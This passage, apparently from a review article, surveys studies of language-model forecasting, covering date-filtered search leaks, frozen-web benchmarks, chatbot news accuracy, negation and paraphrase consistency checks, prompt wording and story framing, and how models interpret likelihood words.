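Overall, the news made almost no difference. GPT-5, the newest of the four, improved from 63% to 66%, while GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each lost between two and four points. GPT-5's gain is about five answers out of 150, which is too few to conclude that stronger models make better use of news. The differences between subjects are also uncertain, because each subject has 25 questions and a single answer changes a model's accuracy by four points.

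The Brier scores in this study are less trustworthy than the accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitics questions right without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. That is impossible if its probabilities agreed with its answers. Correct answers could then have cost at most 0.25 each and wrong ones at most 1, for an average of no more than

$$0.88\times0.25+0.12\times1=0.34.$$

The likely cause is the instruction to give a yes/no answer and a "confidence" between 0 and 1. An answer of "no" with a confidence of 0.85 probably indicates an 85% chance of No, but the scoring formula uses 0.85 as the chance of Yes.

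Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which news misled the models. The first, which they call *recency bias*, is giving too much weight to the latest headlines. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, a model gave a probability of 34% and predicted that the index would stay near 6,000. With news of record highs and analysts' higher targets, it gave 54%. The index was not above 6,050 that day.

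In *rumour overweighting*, a model treats speculation as if it were a decision. A model without news answered "no" with a confidence of 0.85 when asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. After reading headlines from April and May that such an increase was "likely", it switched to "yes" with a confidence of 0.65, but the tariffs never took effect.

*Definition drift* is a change in what the model takes the question to be about. In one case, the question was whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The model first answered "yes", based on earlier years. It switched to "no" after receiving search results that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, because registration for that event opens months earlier.

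The trucking show is the clearest failure of the three, because the model should not have relied on those articles even if its answer had been right. The share index example is much weaker, because a forecast of 54% can be reasonable even when the event doesn't happen, and examples picked after the outcome is known will always include some bad luck.

### How date-restricted search leaks the future

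Karkar and Chopra found that their search service sometimes returned articles from after the date limit, and removed them. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common such leaks are. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they used the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo to search for pages from before the question opened, which gave about 100 pages per question. A language model graded each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (reveals the answer).

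| Share of questions with at least one such page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Page gives strong evidence of the outcome or reveals it | 71% | 81% |
| Page reveals the answer | 41% | 55% |

The grading model agreed exactly with human graders on 76% of a sample of pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

Later information got through in several ways. Some pages had been updated, such as a 2017 missile database that listed launches up to 2023. Some old articles had newer material around them. A 2016 article, for example, had a "related articles" box that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question. Other pages were misdated, including one dated 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

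The fourth kind of leak is the hardest to filter out because the page doesn't mention the event. For a 2021 question about whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts up to 2025. It listed no war, so the answer was almost certainly no.

To see how much the leaks helped, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned a page with the answer:

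| Pages given to the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong evidence or the answer | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.134 overstates the effect of leaks on a typical backtest, because these questions were chosen for having a leak. If a forecaster gained that much on the 41% of questions where Google revealed the answer and nothing on the rest, its average score would improve by about 0.055, which is still almost three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters in October 2025.

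Giving the model an average of more than 70 clean pages per question had no effect on accuracy. Together with Karkar and Chopra's results, this suggests that simply adding articles to a prompt does little to make up for an old cutoff. However, the experiment had to exclude pages that are regularly updated, which are often the most useful to a forecaster. A live forecaster could have read them as they stood on the day of the forecast. The experiment also used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model by the standards of late 2026.

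### A frozen copy of the web

Testers can prevent most of these leaks by saving web pages when a question is new and letting models search only the saved copies. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, introduces *Bench to the Future 2*, which does this for 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year. Each question has about 10,000 saved pages. Models can search and read them almost as they would the live web, and testers can repeat the test as often as they like.

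Even with the saved pages, a model whose training text covers late 2025 may know the answers. Liptay and colleagues had to exclude Claude Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026, because it showed signs of leakage. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have the same problem. The order of the search results can also leak a little information. El Lahib and colleagues point out that the search system, which dates from the first version of the benchmark, ranks the saved pages using live Google results.

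Liptay and colleagues compared models that did their own research with the same models working from ready-made summaries, which other researchers had compiled from the live web when the questions were new:

| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, given summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

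Opus 4.6 did much better when it chose what to read than when it was given ready-made research. Its gain of 0.022 is about as large as the difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 when both did their own research. The other three models did about equally well in both conditions. Liptay and colleagues conclude that ready-made research makes forecasts significantly worse, but their figures clearly show this only for Opus 4.6. Current news is therefore more useful to a model that is good at finding it. The study has no condition without any news, so it can't show how much the research improved forecasts in total.

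Strong models still make the mistakes that Karkar and Chopra describe. One question in Bench to the Future 2 was whether Nigerian university lecturers would declare a strike of at least a week between 15 October and the end of 2025. Their union had just begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said the next phase would be "total". Opus 4.6 estimated a 72% chance of a strike. It had read and paraphrased the president's remark that the union would meet again before deciding, but left this out of its final analysis. A more elaborate system built by Liptay and colleagues estimated 30%, citing progress in the negotiations and the approaching Christmas break. The union suspended the warning strike within days and signed an agreement in December.

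Human experts reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's worst forecasts and found serious errors of reasoning in only 24. Many of the errors involved misjudging whether leaders would do what they had announced. More news would not have helped with the strike question, because the model already had the decisive fact.

### Chatbots and breaking news

Most people who ask about current events use an ordinary chatbot, which may or may not search the web before it answers. After the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in January 2026, some chatbots denied that it had happened. Without a search, a model trained before the capture has only text in which Maduro is still in power. If asked whether he would be president at the end of the year, it could reasonably answer that this was very likely, and the forecast would be badly wrong.

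Search prevents most errors of this kind. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories from 9 to 22 February 2026, usually within a day of publication. With search switched on, the scores were:

| Chatbot | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
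| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |

In a separate test, accuracy fell from 89–97% to 51–61% without search. Search had a far larger effect here than in any of the forecasting experiments, presumably because questions about yesterday's news, unlike forecasting questions, usually have answers that are already online.

Guessing among five options would give only 20% accuracy, so the chatbots got many answers right without having seen the news. Some questions were about older facts. One, based on a story about a Turkish mayor's resignation, asked when the mayor's district had become independent of its neighbour. The options probably also helped. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test on one day's questions without options, average accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower.

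Over 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant source. When a chatbot found a correct source, it almost always gave the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often reported different details.

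The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a false premise. Suzgun and colleagues changed small facts in questions about real events, as a user who misremembered a story might. Chatbots that answered 88% to 96% of the normal questions correctly got only 19% to 70% of the altered ones right, and the worst accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. Noticing the error and finding the right answer were partly separate skills. The chatbot that detected the most false premises (80%) came second in accuracy, behind one that detected only 59% but was better at finding the right source.

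Many forecasting questions also contain a premise. For example, "Will the ceasefire signed on Monday last until Friday?" assumes that a ceasefire was signed on Monday. A chatbot that doesn't search may reject a true premise, as with Maduro's capture. One that does search may instead accept a false one and give a sensible-looking probability for a ceasefire that doesn't exist.

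## Experiments that change the wording of the question or the instructions

Rewording a question can change the probability a model gives, even when its knowledge cutoff and the news available to it stay the same. Researchers who ask each version only once can't tell whether a difference comes from the wording or from the variation between repeated answers to the same question.

Negating a question is a clearer test of a model's consistency than paraphrasing it. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), which audits models' answers to moral dilemmas, notes that two paraphrases might mean different things, so different answers don't prove that the model made an error. But the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100%, so a model has made an error if its forecasts don't.

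### Betting against a contradiction

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that the Federal Reserve will raise rates in December and 0.55 that it will not. One ticket pays $1 if the Fed raises rates, and another pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who trusts the model and buys the first ticket for $0.60 and the second for $0.55 spends $1.15 and gets back $1, losing $0.15 whatever the Fed does. The seller makes $0.15 without any risk, which traders call *arbitrage*.

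Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure that works for any set of logically related forecasts. (The study is separate from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, which has the same first author.) They treat each forecast as the opening price in an automated market whose prices move as people bet. A trader who moves a question's price from $p_0$ to $p$ earns $\log p-\log p_0$ if the answer turns out to be yes and $\log(1-p)-\log(1-p_0)$ if it turns out to be no. The measure, $V$, is the largest profit that a trader can guarantee. For a forecast $a$ for an event and $b$ for its negation, it is

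$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

In the Fed example, $V$ is about 0.023, which a trader earns by moving the two prices to 0.526 and 0.474. The profit is less than 0.15 because each bet moves the price against the trader. $V$ is zero only when the two forecasts add up to 1.

A set of forecasts fails the check if $V$ is 0.01 or more, which is roughly the value for forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 have a $V$ of about 0.057, although their sum is also 0.10 away from 1.

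Paleka and colleagues started from 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions based on news articles, all of which resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' cutoffs. GPT-4o wrote the related questions, and a further check by a language model removed sets without the right logical relation. The models answered each question separately, so they couldn't see their other forecasts. The table shows how often o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed seven of the ten checks:

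| Check | What must hold for events A and B | Failures, forecasting sites | Failures, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Negation | A and not-A add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 27% | 18% |
| And | "A and B" is no more likely than either one, and not too unlikely given both | 24% | 23% |
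| Or | "A or B" is at least as likely as either one, and no more likely than their sum | 48% | 48% |
| And/or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 65% | 57% |
| Conditional | "A and B" equals A times "B, given A" | 41% | 66% |

The failures were sizable. On questions from forecasting sites, o1-mini's average $V$ for negation was 0.07, the value a model would get by giving a 63% chance to both an event and its negation.

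o1-mini failed the paraphrase check about as often as the negation check, so the word "not" doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Any rewording may have a similar effect, and some of the failures may be variation that would occur without any rewording. The consequence and "and" checks are easier to pass because they require only that a forecast stay within a range, while negation and paraphrase require an exact match. The "or" check also allows a range, though, and o1-mini still failed it half the time.

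Paleka and colleagues also tested whether more consistent models forecast better. They compared 14 combinations of model and instructions on questions from forecasting sites and 12 on news questions. The correlation between the average violation across all checks and the Brier score was 0.62 for the first set and 0.49 for the second. Among the individual checks, the conditional check had the strongest correlation with the Brier score, at 0.92 and 0.71. The negation check's correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, but with only 12 data points, the second is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.3.

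Consistency and accuracy are linked partly because better models are better at both. Error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, also correlate with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The models' cutoffs differ too, and a later cutoff can improve a model's Brier score without making its forecasts more consistent. So a model that contradicts itself is probably a worse forecaster, but checking consistency can't replace scoring forecasts against outcomes.

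### How much of the mismatch is chance

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, with web search limited to pages from before each question's release. GPT-5.1 also forecast a negated version of nearly every question, written by Claude Opus 4.7. The experiment was mainly a test of a method for repairing inconsistent forecasts, but the forecasts from before the repair also help to separate the effect of wording from chance.

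GPT-5.1's forecasts for a question and its negation should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by about 22 percentage points (the root mean square, from a mean squared difference of 0.047). Its Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on the negated ones. A consistent forecaster would score the same on both, because a 70% forecast for an event and a 30% forecast for its negation have the same error. GPT-5.1 scored 0.024 worse on the negated questions, a larger difference than the 0.020 gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters in October 2025.

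Yuan and colleagues then ran each question ten times and averaged the forecasts, which cut the average squared miss to 0.011. If the miss has a part $N$ that varies randomly between runs and a part $S$ that stays the same, averaging ten runs divides only the first part by ten:

$$N+S=0.047,\qquad \frac{N}{10}+S=0.011.$$

This gives $N\approx0.040$ and $S\approx0.007$. About 85% of the squared mismatch was therefore random variation, some of which probably came from the search returning different pages each time. The lasting mismatch between "will" and "will not" was around 8 or 9 points.

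Negated questions also seem to produce more erratic answers. Averaging ten runs improved the Brier score on the original questions by 0.010, which implies that a single forecast typically varied by about 10 points around its average. The same calculation gives about 17 points for the negated questions. One possible reason is that the model sometimes missed the negation and answered the original question. If it gives 5% to both an event and its negation, the two forecasts add up to 10%, which is 90 points short of 100%. One such mistake in every 20 answers would add 0.04 to the average squared difference from 100%, which is nearly all of that average.

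Random variation between runs explains much less when a question has several possible outcomes. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 forecast each outcome separately in sets where exactly one had to happen. The probabilities' total was off from 100% by about 47 percentage points, and averaging ten runs only reduced this gap to 42. Small errors add up across outcomes. If a model overestimates each of five outcomes by 8 points, its probabilities total 140%.

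Current models are much more consistent when everything they need is in the prompt. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models invented records and asked related questions in separate conversations. One item was about whether a textile plant would close, according to several newspapers with different track records. The probability of closure has to equal the probability that a given paper is careful times the probability of closure if it is, plus the same product for a careless paper. With the correct figures this is

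$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374\approx0.307.$$

A model's answers are inconsistent if its direct answer differs from the total implied by its other answers. To test how much this mismatch depends on wording, Potash worded some questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The table gives the results in log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

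| Model | Average mismatch | Variation between wordings | Mismatch that persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The first column covers 90 items in one wording. The other two columns cover a smaller set of items in all three wordings and give more weight to large errors, which is why DeepSeek's persistent mismatch can exceed its average.

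Gemini and GLM have the same average mismatch, but averaging over wordings removes most of GLM's and leaves Gemini's. Potash asked each version only once, so the variation between wordings is an upper limit on the effect of the wording itself. The measured variation also combines the variation of several answers, so a single forecast would change less.

The models did well on the simplest check, which was whether a set of probabilities added up to 1. The median miss was at most 0.02 for every model. This doesn't necessarily conflict with GPT-5.1's miss of 22 points, which is based on the average squared miss. That measure gives a lot of weight to a few very bad answers, which a median ignores. Potash's models are also newer, and they didn't search the web, so all of a model's answers drew on the same information.

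*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which introduces the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, also found that most models were highly consistent. One check was whether a model gave bitcoin at least as high a chance of passing $200,000 as of passing $220,000. These were outcomes of the same event, and a model can probably avoid contradictions more easily when it sees both outcomes at once. Someone who wants consistent numbers for several outcomes could therefore ask about all of them in one question.

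### "Will" against "will not"

If a model tends to say yes, its forecast depends on whether the question asks if an event will happen or if it will not. Suppose the model would give the event probability $p$ without this bias, but adds $b$ to the probability of whatever the question proposes. It then answers $p+b$ to "Will it happen?" and $1-p+b$ to "Will it not happen?" The two answers add up to $1+2b$, so a bias of 5 percentage points towards yes gives a total of 110%.

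*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* found that LLaMA 3.3 and GPT-5.4 tended to answer yes when asked whether a scientific advance would happen, while most other models tended to answer no. These tendencies could come from a bias towards one word or from a forecast of how fast science will move. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since all the models also predicted later dates than the true ones, with median errors from four months to over two years. Asking each question in reverse as well would help to distinguish the two explanations. A bias towards the word "no" would make a model's probabilities for a question and its reverse add up to less than 100%, whereas they would still add up to 100% if the model were only forecasting slow progress.

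The form of the negation can also affect a model's answer. Most people would hear "Won't the Fed raise rates in December?" as a suggestion that the Fed will, despite the "not". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that such questions can encourage a model to agree with whoever is asking. To avoid this, it uses matched openings such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that".

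Pairs of questions that ask about "more" and "less" often aren't exact opposites. "Will the index close higher?" and "Will the index close lower?" leave out the case where it doesn't change, and "Will the Fed raise rates?" and "Will the Fed cut rates?" leave out the Fed's most common decision, which is to keep rates unchanged. The probabilities in each pair should add up to less than 100%, so a tester who treats the two questions as opposites could mistake consistent forecasts for a contradiction.

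The wording of the news in a prompt also affects forecasts, though perhaps less than it should. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), three model set-ups gave a probability before and after reading new information. When the text presented the information as fact, the forecasts moved in the expected direction by 19 to 25 points on average. Presenting it as reported by others reduced the movement by only 2.0 points for Qwen3 and 4.8 points in another set-up. Qwen3's forecasts therefore moved about nine-tenths as far on hearsay as on fact. Some reports are very reliable, so no single reduction is right for all of them, but the small reductions are consistent with the examples in which a model treated speculation about tariffs as a decision.

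The wording of a forecast can change what a model does with it. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested three models on high-stakes decisions in which the prompt could give either the chance of a good outcome or the chance of a bad one. A 90% chance of success is the same as a 10% chance of failure, but switching between the two wordings changed the category of advice in 34% of matched comparisons. The figure fell to 7% when the prompt gave both probabilities. The study measured advice rather than forecasts, but the result matters to anyone who passes one model's forecast to another.

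### The form of the answer

The required answer format can distort a forecast even if the model's probability estimate doesn't change. For example, Karkar and Chopra asked for a yes/no answer plus a "confidence", which the models seem to have interpreted in two ways. On the S&P 500 question, "no" with a confidence of 0.34 makes sense only as a 34% chance of yes, because a model with 34% confidence in "no" should have answered "yes". On the question of whether tariffs on China would exceed 150%, "no" with a confidence of 0.85 makes sense only as an 85% chance of no.

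Tariffs did not exceed 150%, so a forecast of a 15% chance of yes scores $0.15^2=0.0225$. If the scoring program reads the same answer as an 85% chance of yes, the score is $0.85^2=0.7225$. Asking for "the probability that the answer is yes" avoids this misreading.

In experiments so far, smaller changes of format have mattered much less. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that models did slightly better when asked to give a range before their final probability than when asked directly for a number and a confidence level.

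### Thirty-eight prompts for the same questions

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the questions the same and changed the instructions around them. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, they tested 38 prompts on four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B). The models answered 100 ForecastBench questions without being given any news. The questions resolved in December 2024, after all four models' knowledge cutoffs. The plain prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100% in a fixed format. The other 37 added or changed something, such as a request to reason step by step, the role of a superforecaster, or a remark that the answer was very important to the user's career.

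Some of the results are in the table. The last column shows the change in Brier score from the plain prompt, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Prompt | Average distance of forecasts from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 13.4 points | |
| "Out of 100 similar cases" | 15.2 points | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | 15.9 points | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 points | −0.011 |
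| Superforecaster role | 17.1 points | −0.001 |
| Important to my career | 13.4 points | +0.004 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 points | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | 17.5 points | +0.033 |

No prompt was significantly better than the plain one in the main analysis, which allows for differences between questions and between models. Two were significantly worse. One was the Bayesian prompt, an instruction to start with a prior probability and update it using the details of the case. The other was "Propose, evaluate, select", an instruction to think of several answers and choose the best.

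The results don't rule out that some prompts help. The best prompt's improvement was 0.014, with a margin of error of about 0.011 either way. Schoenegger and colleagues report a p-value of 0.774 for it after correcting for the number of prompts, but they seem to have applied the correction twice. The test statistic of −2.56 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01 before correction and 0.13 after it, which is much lower than 0.774 but still not significant. In a simpler analysis that ignores the differences between questions and models, three prompts were significantly better even after correction: "out of 100 similar cases", starting from the base rate, and first naming a general principle.

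An improvement of 0.014 would also matter, because the best and worst of the four models were only 0.019 apart, at 0.208 and 0.227.

### Different numbers, same accuracy

A prompt can change a model's forecasts a lot while barely changing its average accuracy. The superforecaster role made the models' forecasts more confident, moving the average from 13.4 to 17.1 points away from 50%, but it improved their Brier score by only 0.001.

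This can happen because a bolder forecast gains on some questions and loses on others. Suppose a prompt turns every forecast of 60% into 70%. The score improves from 0.16 to 0.09 when the event happens and worsens from 0.36 to 0.49 when it doesn't. If 65% of the events happen, the gains and losses cancel out exactly:

$$0.65\times0.07-0.35\times0.13=0.$$

The average score is then the same for both prompts, but a user who asks about a single event gets a forecast of 60% from one and 70% from the other.

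The remark about the user's career is an even better example, because it contains no information about the event or how to forecast it. In the simpler analysis, its average effect on the Brier score was 0.000. But the change in score on individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.091, about the effect of moving a forecast near 50% by nine percentage points. Some of this variation may be random, though Schoenegger and colleagues used the setting that minimizes randomness.

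Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning produced the most extreme forecasts, which may be part of why it made them worse. Extremeness can't be the whole explanation, because step-by-step reasoning and "propose, evaluate, select" made the forecasts about equally extreme, but only "propose, evaluate, select" made them worse. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian reasoning without doing the calculation properly.

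A second study used the same questions to test longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. The 18 new prompts included combinations of the more promising ones from the first study, prompts written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic tools, and prompts from earlier research. None was significantly better than the plain prompt. One was worse by 0.023, even though superforecasters had written it. With that prompt, the model had to give odds instead of a percentage, then new odds under two or three related conditions, and finally an overall answer.

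The prompt had a large effect on the average forecast here too. For the same questions and models, the average was 50% with the superforecasters' prompt and 38% with one that combined base rates and "out of 100 similar cases". The reasoning models were no more accurate than the others, with average scores of 0.216 and 0.217.

All six models are now old, and the questions left little room for prompts to improve the forecasts. For example, no prompt can do much to help a model without a weather forecast decide whether a French weather station will be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December. Instructions might matter more for a current model that has to plan searches and weigh conflicting articles.

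### Forecasts told as stories

In 2023, two economists found that GPT-4 seemed to forecast far better in fiction than when asked directly. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a cutoff of September 2021 and asked about events in 2022. The direct prompt listed the nominees for an Academy Award and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. Each prompt ran 100 times. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the actual winner:

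| Award | Asked directly | In a story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4 often didn't answer the direct question. For Best Actor, it declined to predict in 48% of runs and named several people in 26%. In the remaining 26 runs, it chose the winner, Will Smith, 19 times (73%). For Best Actress, counting only the runs that named one person raises the share that chose the winner from 13% to about 22%. GPT-4 still chose the winner more often with the story prompt in both cases, but much of the story's advantage came from getting the model to name one person.

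These percentages aren't probabilities either. A model that gives one nominee a 35% chance and each of the other four a smaller one could name the same person in every story. GPT-4 named the supporting actor Troy Kotsur 100 times out of 100, but that doesn't mean it gave him a 100% chance of winning. Results also varied between models, with GPT-3.5's stories giving the award Kotsur won to J. K. Simmons 83% of the time.

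Pham and Cunningham checked for leakage by asking the models about outcomes that nobody could have predicted from text up to September 2021, including winning lottery numbers and the last four teams in the 2022 college basketball tournament. Both models failed with both kinds of prompt. This makes it unlikely that the models were looking up answers online, but later training could still have exposed them to a few famous results.

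The questions narrowed the field by listing the nominees, who were announced months after the cutoff. The supporting-actor question listed them alphabetically, except that Kotsur came first. Lists published after a ceremony often put the winner first, so the order may have been a hint. The order can't explain the whole difference between the prompts, because the direct version used the same list.

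In May 2024, Pham and Cunningham repeated the experiment with updated models. GPT-4's training text then ran to December 2023 and included the award results. It named the right Best Actor every time with both prompts, but it named the Best Picture winner, *CODA*, in only 2% of direct answers and in all the stories. So a story can also bring out a fact from the training text that a direct question doesn't. This makes the 2023 experiment harder to interpret, since any award results that had leaked into the earlier training text would have shown up mainly in the stories.

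The results for inflation were much weaker. Both models refused in all 100 runs when asked directly for US inflation and unemployment, so there were no direct answers to compare with the stories. In stories where an unnamed economics professor gave the figures in a lecture, the figures were mostly wrong. In stories where Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gave them in a speech, GPT-4's range of answers included consumers' inflation expectations in every month, but actual inflation was often at the edge of the range or outside it. The range was also wide. For October 2021, one month after the cutoff, the middle 90% of answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%.

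GPT-4's unemployment figures in Powell's speech were better, with a narrow range that included the true rate every month. Telling GPT-4 that Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 made both sets of forecasts worse. The inflation figures fell when they should have risen, even though the prompt also mentioned an embargo on Russian oil and gas.

Lu tested the idea more rigorously on 12 newer models, with the same news articles for both prompts and the average or median of five runs for each question. The story was a conversation set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, who were never wrong, discussed the outcome. On the main set of 334 Metaculus questions, it made 11 of the 12 models less accurate:

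| Model | Brier score, asked directly | Brier score, in a story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

The average loss across all 12 models was 0.040. Only Qwen3-235B did better, and by less than the margin of error. On another 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news on the day each question opened, the story made ten models worse and two Qwen models better.

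The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their models differed in how often they refused to make predictions. GPT-4 in 2023 often refused, and putting the question in a story avoided these refusals. The models in Lu's study mostly answered when asked, so a story could only change the probabilities they gave. Those changes had little to do with the evidence. For instance, in the stories, both Claude Sonnet models gave a probability of about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

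## What numbers models attach to likelihood words

The experiments above asked models for numbers. News reports and forecasts often use likelihood words instead, and people don't always agree on what these words mean.

### How people read likelihood words

In *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, Mosteller and Youtz (1990) compiled 20 studies in which people assigned probabilities to 52 expressions. The participants were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies. "Impossible" averaged about 1% and "certain" 95%.

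Mosteller and Youtz found a rule that adding "very" to a likelihood word halves its distance from the nearer end of the scale, while negating the word puts it at that same halved distance from the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points from 100%, then "very likely" means 85% and "unlikely" means 15%. "Likely" and "unlikely" are therefore asymmetric, adding up to 85% rather than 100%. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found the same asymmetry for all expressions except those with the word "chance".

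"Possible" was the main word the studies disagreed on. Its average ranged from 27% to 55% across nine studies compared in Spedden and Ryan's *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications* (1992). Their own survey shows that these averages are also misleading. They asked 76 graduate students how likely a "possible human carcinogen" was to cause cancer in humans. The mean answer was 43%, but only three students gave a number between 31% and 49%. About a third said 50%, and many others gave much lower numbers.

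"Possible" can reasonably be read in two ways. Strictly, it rules out only a probability of zero, but in conversation it often suggests a real chance. People also use it for the best case, as in the title of a study by Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*. Someone who says a share price could "possibly" reach $100 may be naming the highest price they can imagine.

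Much of this research is over 35 years old, but the meanings seem to have changed little. Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider surveyed 123 people for *Perception of Probability Words* and concluded that they read such words much as people did in the 1950s. Nationality doesn't matter much either, at least among English speakers. In a large quiz that Kucharski describes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Americans' estimates were only 1.03 times as high as Britons'.

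### Eleven words and nineteen models

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, compared 19 models with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz. They asked each model to rate eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", ten times each, using whole numbers from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 0 as definitely not happening, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as definitely happening. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Llama 3 8B, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which now have successors.

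On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do. Their numbers hardly varied for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The biggest difference between models and people was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The numbers for this word also varied more from model to model than those for any other.

An average of 51 is very close to the most common answer in Spedden and Ryan's survey, so many models may have adopted one of the two human readings. The prompt may have encouraged this by mentioning 50 as a reference point. Petridis and colleagues used only one version of the instructions, so their results can't show how much mentioning 50 affected the answers.

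They also checked whether opposite words add up to 100. The table shows how far the sum was from 100:

| Pair | People | Models | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | −2 | −0.1 | 1.2 |
| very unlikely / very likely | −7 | −4.3 | 2.9 |
| improbable / probable | −16 | −8.8 | 6.9 |
| unlikely / likely | −15 | −4.3 | 5.4 |

The halving rule gives the human gap of −15 for "unlikely" and "likely" when "likely" means 70%, which is expected because the rule was fitted to largely the same data. Models use the words more symmetrically, so at least one word in each pair means a different probability in a model's forecast than it does to a human reader.

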